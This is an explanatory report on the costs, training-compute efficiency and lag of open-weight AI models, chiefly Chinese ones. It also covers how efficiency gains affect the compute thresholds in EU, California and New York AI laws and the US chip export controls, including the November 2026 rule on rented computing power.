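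Independent hosts' prices are better evidence of what a model costs to run. Any company with enough processors can offer an open-weight model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving it. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Unless that host was selling at a loss, its costs were at most $0.18. If DeepSeek's costs were no higher, its gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct cost of serving users, was at least about 36 percent.

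This is one price for one small model, and some hosts save money by storing parameters with fewer bits. Closed models have no such check, because no independent host can run Claude and undercut Anthropic.

Chinese companies' own figures also suggest that low prices don't always mean losses. Huxiu's article reports gross margins of about 50 percent at Z.ai and 70 percent on MiniMax's sales to business customers, but War on the Rocks describes price wars that destroy margins across the Chinese industry. Both may be right, since gross margin excludes research and training costs, and conditions differ between companies.

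The price difference isn't enough to determine which models take less compute to run unless Anthropic's margins are known. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is priced at three times as much as GLM-5 per input token and five times as much per output token. If both developers had a gross margin of 50 percent, Sonnet would also cost three to five times as much to serve. If Anthropic's margin were instead 83 percent on input and 90 percent on output, while the margin on GLM-5 stayed at 50 percent, the two models would cost about the same to serve.

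Prices can also change while serving costs stay the same. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

### American open-weight models as a check

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often conflate "open-weight" with "Chinese". American open-weight models make it possible to separate the two.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release, but training its 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, scored 94.1 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for this period, while Llama scored 86. The gap between these two open-weight models is as large as what people usually describe as the gap between open and closed models.

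A closer comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which came out within two weeks of each other and took almost the same compute to train. Qwen scored five ECI points higher, which by the Llama measure is equivalent to about four times the compute. However, the statistical ranges of the two scores overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods for its closed models. OpenAI's model also takes much less compute to run, with 5.1 billion active parameters against Qwen's 22 billion.

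Neither money nor open weights guarantees a short lag behind the frontier. Amazon had far more money for compute than Moonshot, but its open-weight model Ergo came out 175 days behind the frontier and scored below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese and American open-weight models were about three months apart in December 2026.

Closed Chinese models are not obviously efficient either. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used three times the training compute of the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The two score nearly the same, partly because Epoch AI tested a version of Qwen3-Max that doesn't reason at length. Epoch AI also guesses that ByteDance's closed Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size. A few developers, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's open-weight team, get the strongest results per unit of training compute. Other companies that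 publish their weights or work in China have not matched them.

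## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Better methods and better training text let OpenAI surpass GPT-4 with gpt-oss-120b, using far less training compute. Estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of less than 2 to about 60, partly because researchers measure different things.

### Effective compute and catching up

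Researchers express progress in methods as extra compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3. A training run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with this year's methods then counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, measured against last year's methods. Most researchers call this gain algorithmic progress, although it usually includes the effect of better training text.

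Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to match an existing capability. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a leading developer reach a new capability. Measuring it requires knowing, for example, how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match GPT-5, and nobody has done that training run. Researchers instead extrapolate from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes.

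Catching up can be faster because followers can distil existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the older language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation made it much easier to match BERT but did not help anyone surpass it.

### Estimates from text prediction and benchmarks

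*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate comes from fitting a version of Hoffmann's loss formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text. In this version, each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training tokens by constant factors.

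This estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the result much too high or too low. Epoch AI reports that the interval widened with updated data, to between a factor of 1.5 and a factor of 64 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with benchmarks instead. They put 179 models on one scale, using the method behind the ECI, and assumed that

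capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from 12 models in three Llama families, chosen because Meta used one recipe within each family. Among leading models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year of that improvement through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

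The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Llama 3.1's scores rise less with compute, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho's team could not explain the difference. The value of k also affects comparisons between developers. Llama 3.1 suggests that a tenfold lead in compute is worth eight ECI points. If the older families give a better estimate, the lead is worth more, and open-weight models that trail by eight points look more efficient than they do under Llama 3.1's k.

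### The estimate of 16 to 60 times

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured catch-up progress directly in 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across these scores, and by a factor of about 60 a year in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

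The trend lines are based on few models, and the results for individual scores ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 largely determined the result. Many people consider both models inefficient, and if the first model to reach a score wasted compute, the next one makes the efficiency gain look too large. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

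Scher repeated his analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so a critic withdrew the claim that these models were the main reason the estimate was so high. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and reasoning models move some compute from training to use.

Two Alibaba models give some idea of how much this last point matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 46-fold a year. The newer model reasons at length and wrote seven times as many tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, but it uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so it still needed only about a third of the inference compute.

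Scher and his critic ended up with fairly similar predictions. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic predicted a 13-fold fall. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so current scores can't directly show whose prediction was closer.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
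| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8–5.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 times | 1–50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200 times (his overall judgement) |

Anson Ho, the first author of both other studies, now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But he finds this rate suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

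### Gains that appear only at large scale

Part of the explanation may be that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared today's Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward.

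They replaced individual parts of a small Transformer, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents each token's position, with older versions and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested improvements, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 expected if the separate gains had multiplied. Adding estimates from other work for mixture of experts, better text and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate by Ho's team implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

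Gundlach's team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. The loss above the unavoidable minimum followed these curves, where C is the training compute:

- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. For every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, an LSTM's compute must increase about 24-fold to match the Transformer's loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. A Transformer with several older parts had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so replacing those parts saves about the same share of compute at any size.

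The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's split between parameters and tokens | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total gain is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just a factor of 20.

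Measured efficiency can rise without any new invention, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so modern mixture-of-experts models would appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, just because developers train larger ones. Their advantage over dense Transformers would stay at a factor of 2.

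These numbers are much less certain than the general pattern. By the usual formula, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to more than 60,000 times that compute. Varying the difference between the exponents by up to 25 percent gives total gains from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better. The study does not cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

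*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further does nothing until T grows too. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs precisely because they kept making their runs larger. If so, researchers with fixed compute might find methods that work better at their own scale.

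### Better training text

Better training text also accounts for much of the measured progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models from scratch on these combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the oldest text with the newest reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for replacing the oldest recipe with the newest.

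Using the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. This is well below the other estimates, but the experiment left out synthetic text, reinforcement learning and any gains that appear only in large runs. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity for mediocre text and need more of it.

Millidge (2025, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*) also credits data with most of the gains but sees algorithms contributing more recently, through reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's latent attention and the Muon optimiser. If better text is the main source of progress, a lab trying to catch up needs access to good text, or to a strong model that can write it, as much as it needs published designs.

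### What the rates imply after two years

If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10²⁶/r² FLOP in two years. The last column estimates the cost of renting processors for that training from DeepSeek-V3's pre-training (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for about $5.3 million).

| Yearly fall | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Rental cost after two years |
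|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $18 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.5 million |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $630,000 |

The original run would cost about $160 million at the same rate. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, matching that run after two years would take slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3 did. If it falls by a factor of 16, matching the run would take about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys also doubles about every two years, which would halve the costs in the table. These figures exclude failed experiments, staff and data.

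A factor of 3 is probably too low for catching up, because it leaves out post-training, and even Scher's critic thinks so. The higher rates depend on several assumptions:

- **The first model was reasonably efficient.** If its developer wasted compute, as xAI probably did with Grok 4, others will match it sooner. Matching a well-trained model will take longer.
- **Small runs benefit as much as large ones.** The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues assumes this because they had too little data to test it. If some gains need a large run, the requirement will fall more slowly as the run shrinks.
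- **Followers can learn from stronger models.** Catching up would slow down if closed developers managed to keep their models' outputs from rivals.
- **Benchmarks capture the capability.** Training for the tests makes the fall look faster than it is.
- **Pre-training remains most of the work.** Few developers publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so most estimates leave it out.

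The projection is least reliable for knowledge of rare facts. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 910 billion parameters, and one trained with 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP would have 57 billion. Better methods might let the smaller model reason as well as the larger one, but it would have only a sixteenth of the capacity to store facts. A mixture-of-experts design or a search tool could partly make up for this.

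### Falling prices

The price of using a model of a given quality has also fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running science, maths and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Among the models with the best combination of price and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

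Prices per token fell even faster, by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year in a study by Cottier and colleagues. But newer models often write more tokens, so the drop in price per token overstates how much a user saves on a task.

To separate better methods from other causes of falling prices, Gundlach's team looked only at open-weight models, where competition between hosts keeps margins low, and removed the effect of better hardware. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho's team and to a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weak support for the estimate, because Gundlach's team measured the cost of running models and Ho's team measured the compute for training them. A smaller model usually lowers both, but overtraining lowers running costs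 and raises training compute.

It is unclear whether the price per completed task is still falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that its quality-adjusted index of price per task rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025 to July 2026, but the interval runs from −0.61 to +1.45, so the price could have fallen or risen. The paper has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best quality for their cost, and it assumes that each model used as many tokens throughout the period as it did in summer 2026. The data are too sparse to contradict the earlier fall or to show that it has stopped.

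### Why total compute keeps growing

A developer whose methods become six times as efficient could rebuild last year's model with a sixth of the compute, but rivals would soon offer a better one. In the 2025 study by Ho's team, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At constant compute, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year. A developer that used all the compute it saved to train a stronger model would therefore still fall behind unless it also bought more compute.

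Finding better methods takes compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those whose experiments needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. The true figures are higher, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers and left out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. Those later tests matter because many ideas that look good in small runs do not work in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has pointed out.

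Customers also use the savings to run models more often and on harder tasks. If compute per task falls fivefold and people run ten times as many tasks, total compute doubles. The most capable models reason at greater length, too. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on its tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of matching older scores fell. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on running the models.

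## What does this mean for rules based on compute?

The European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of compute. The United States limits the computing power that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Both kinds of rule are based on the assumption that capable models need a lot of compute, and efficient models weaken that assumption.

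### Why regulators count training compute

Regulators can't test a model until it exists, but they can ask about its training compute before training starts, because developers reserve processors beforehand and can calculate the total. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give these reasons for using compute, but call it an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

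In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training begins. The developer's estimate of training compute must be accurate to within 30 percent.

### What counts towards the line

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended up to July 2026. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this high-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Open-weight developers are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but the Commission's *General FAQ*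 explains that this exemption ends once a model is in this class.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to count. Developers include:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- writing synthetic training data that is not public, including any text they later discard

They can leave out:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly available
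- training the teacher model used for distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- exploratory research and tests of the model

Every operation counts the same, whether it uses 4 bits or 16.

Counting reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute matters more as developers do more of it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. GLM-5's pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations for each of the model's 40 billion active parameters, so about 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would take GLM-5 over the EU's threshold.

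The treatment of distillation leaves a larger gap. For the 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, leaving out the teacher roughly halves the total.

Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek built this student on a model from Alibaba, so the limit would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost 600 times less, yet it gave the student most of R1's ability on competition maths. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present and says it may change its approach.

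California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Developers count the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

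New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute. Developers could easily stay under that limit. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 creating the R1 dataset, and fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost about $3,000 at the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3.

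### Where open-weight models fall

The table applies the usual formula for training compute to published open-weight models. The figures for Llama and Nemotron match Epoch AI's. All of them cover only pre-training.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Multiple of the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 |
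| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 33 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.31 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.17 |

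The two models above the line are dense models from 2024, and several of the newer ones below it are more capable.

Kimi K3 is probably close to the EU's compute threshold, which it would cross after 16 trillion tokens of pre-training. It would need 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. None of the open-weight models in the table comes near California's threshold, and even GPT-5 would be below it if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right.

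Outsiders can't reliably check whether a closed model is above a compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. For many closed models, it inferred the compute from test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, because efficient models get scores that usually take more compute. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 in this list, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below California's threshold, while the much higher forum estimate is above it.

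### How a fixed line ages

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it needs only a tenth as much is

months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(r).

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The last column shows how much compute it would take in December 2026, 28 months later, to reach a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 |
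|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |

At the fastest rate, training a model with that capability would now take less than 10²³ FLOP, the much lower threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. But that rate is the least certain, especially over such a long period and for such small training runs.

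By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU's threshold, while training the more capable gpt-oss-120b took less than half of the threshold.

Whether a regulator should respond by lowering the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. It has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover every model with a fixed dangerous capability, but rise with the size of the largest training runs if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years to keep covering only the most advanced models. To keep covering every model with the dangerous capability, it should fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth of the other figure, even at the slowest rate in the table.

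The EU AI Act mainly serves the second purpose. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold but well behind the frontier can therefore ask for an exemption. The Act also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission had not changed it by July 2026.

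### The case for and against thresholds

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Small models regularly outperform older, larger ones, and better data, longer reasoning and tools can all improve a model without adding much training compute. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker wants them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

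Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that it is easy to calculate, known before deployment and verifiable by outsiders who have the right access. They would first use a threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence to decide what a developer must do.

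Open-weight models support Hooker's doubts about compute thresholds for models that follow the frontier. The EU's filter, for example, would probably have missed Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. The filter works better for models that reach a capability first, since these have mostly come from developers with very large training runs. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to learn early about a new capability, but not to find every developer who has it later.

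The main alternatives have gaps of their own:

- **Capability tests** measure what regulators care about, and the EU's Act allows the Commission to use them. But they come after most of the training, and developers can train for the tests or miss abilities that only show up with better tools.
- **Developer size**, such as California's revenue line, spares small companies and universities. It can also spare a small company with a strong model. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released K3.
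- **Total compute** would include experiments, which take most of a leading developer's research budget. It would catch a company that splits its work over many runs, but a large total doesn't show that any one model is dangerous.

A regulator can combine these measures. The EU combines compute with a power to designate other models, and California combines compute with revenue. Neither combination automatically covers an efficient model from a small company, so someone has to notice the model and test it.

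### Wider access and a higher frontier

Better methods help large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown separate two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher capability with the compute it already has.

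Suppose a small developer can afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and a large one can afford 10²⁶. If methods become three times as efficient, the small developer can train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the large one can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶, which perhaps nobody has built before.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will get them later. They want governments to use the time in between to prepare defences. At the rates in the table above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would follow after 10 to 25 months, and distillation or copying could shorten that delay. Their conclusion depends on everyone being able to use the new methods. A small developer that keeps a large improvement secret could overtake a bigger rival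 for a while.

### Do efficient Chinese models show that export controls failed?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Many people took Kimi K3 as evidence that the controls don't work. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis had written days before the launch that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that both the controls and the huge American investment in data centres are based on the assumption that compute determines capability. In her view, scarcity pushed Moonshot to innovate, and a small team with good judgement can reduce the compute a frontier model needs.

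However, Moonshot may not have been short of chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited the company's research but added that Chinese companies can easily rent processors abroad. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says, citing the White House, that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. If he is right, K3 is stronger evidence of a gap in the controls than of developers' ability to do without advanced chips.

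Defenders of the controls also point to limits that a single strong model doesn't reveal:

- **Experiments.** Qian writes that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which also makes it harder to recruit people from American companies. She considers the supply of advanced chips and memory China's main constraint, and expects its abundant electricity to make up for only part of the shortage.
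- **Model size.** Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reports that Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is behind schedule. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims that this model matches others with 2 to 3 trillion.
- **Service.** Somaia accepts that a small company may be unable to afford to serve the frontier model it has trained. Dean Ball of OpenAI believes that a lack of computing capacity is one reason China allows its companies to give their best models away, though OpenAI competes with them.

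The evidence on size is the most specific, but it comes from unnamed sources, who blame safeguards against distillation as well as chips. The claims about experiments and service fit the large differences in spending between American and Chinese companies, but they don't show how much better Chinese models would be without the controls.

One release can't settle the question, because K3's scores reflect Moonshot's methods, rented chips, a larger training run and possibly some distillation. A short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed either. Llama 3.1's scores suggest that a tenfold lead in compute is worth only about seven months. If so, controls that kept Chinese developers at a tenth of American compute could be working and still leave a gap of well under a year.

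### The rule on rented computing power

In November 2026, the US government moved to close the rental gap with a new rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company headquartered there. The rule also applies to several other countries, including Russia and Iran.

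The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, across one data centre or several that work as one. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per operation, so it adjusts for precision, unlike the EU's threshold. An H100 processor performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so about 750 H100s would reach the threshold.

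A company with 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about five months. At the same speed, pre-training K3 would take 14 to 27 months, depending on the number of training tokens. A company that stayed under the threshold could therefore still train an efficient model like last year's, but would struggle to train a new flagship model. It might get around this by using several unconnected data centres, although dividing one large run between them is difficult.

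Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers also need a licence if someone else uses the computing power to train or supply models for Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already renting computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and that BIS will decide case by case. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

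The rule is too new to have shown its effect. Reuters' sources say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. They also say chips available in China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027. The company has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

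The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on its Ascend processors. He thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks Chinese companies could become less vulnerable to such restrictions over time. He wants to judge China's progress by models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Doing so would avoid much of the confusion about K3.

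### Would limits on experiments slow better methods?

Some proposals would restrict compute for research as well as for large training runs, to slow the improvements in methods that make compute thresholds outdated. Barnett used his list of 36 innovations to test how much such restrictions might have slowed these improvements. He checked the experiments in each original paper against two kinds of cap, one on total operations and one on hardware speed.

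The two caps would block different work. The experiments for the original Transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about what a single H100 can do in a day at half its top speed. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many processors, needed almost no operations in total but ran on hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and don't need a long training run to check.

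About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

The comparison may overstate the effect of caps, since researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments or run them for longer. It may also understate the effect, because it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. The comparison also omits post-training methods and innovations that closed developers keep secret.

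The result may also change as experiments grow. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, slightly more than the threshold in the new US rule. Caps or export controls at that level could then affect around half of new methods, though a Chinese company could also use domestic chips.

### US policy on distillation and open-weight models

The US government has so far acted more firmly on chips than on models. In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. GZERO Media reports that more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter to the administration opposing restrictions on open-weight models. They argued that a ban would weaken competition and leave the technology with a few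 providers. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or add safeguards once people have downloaded it.

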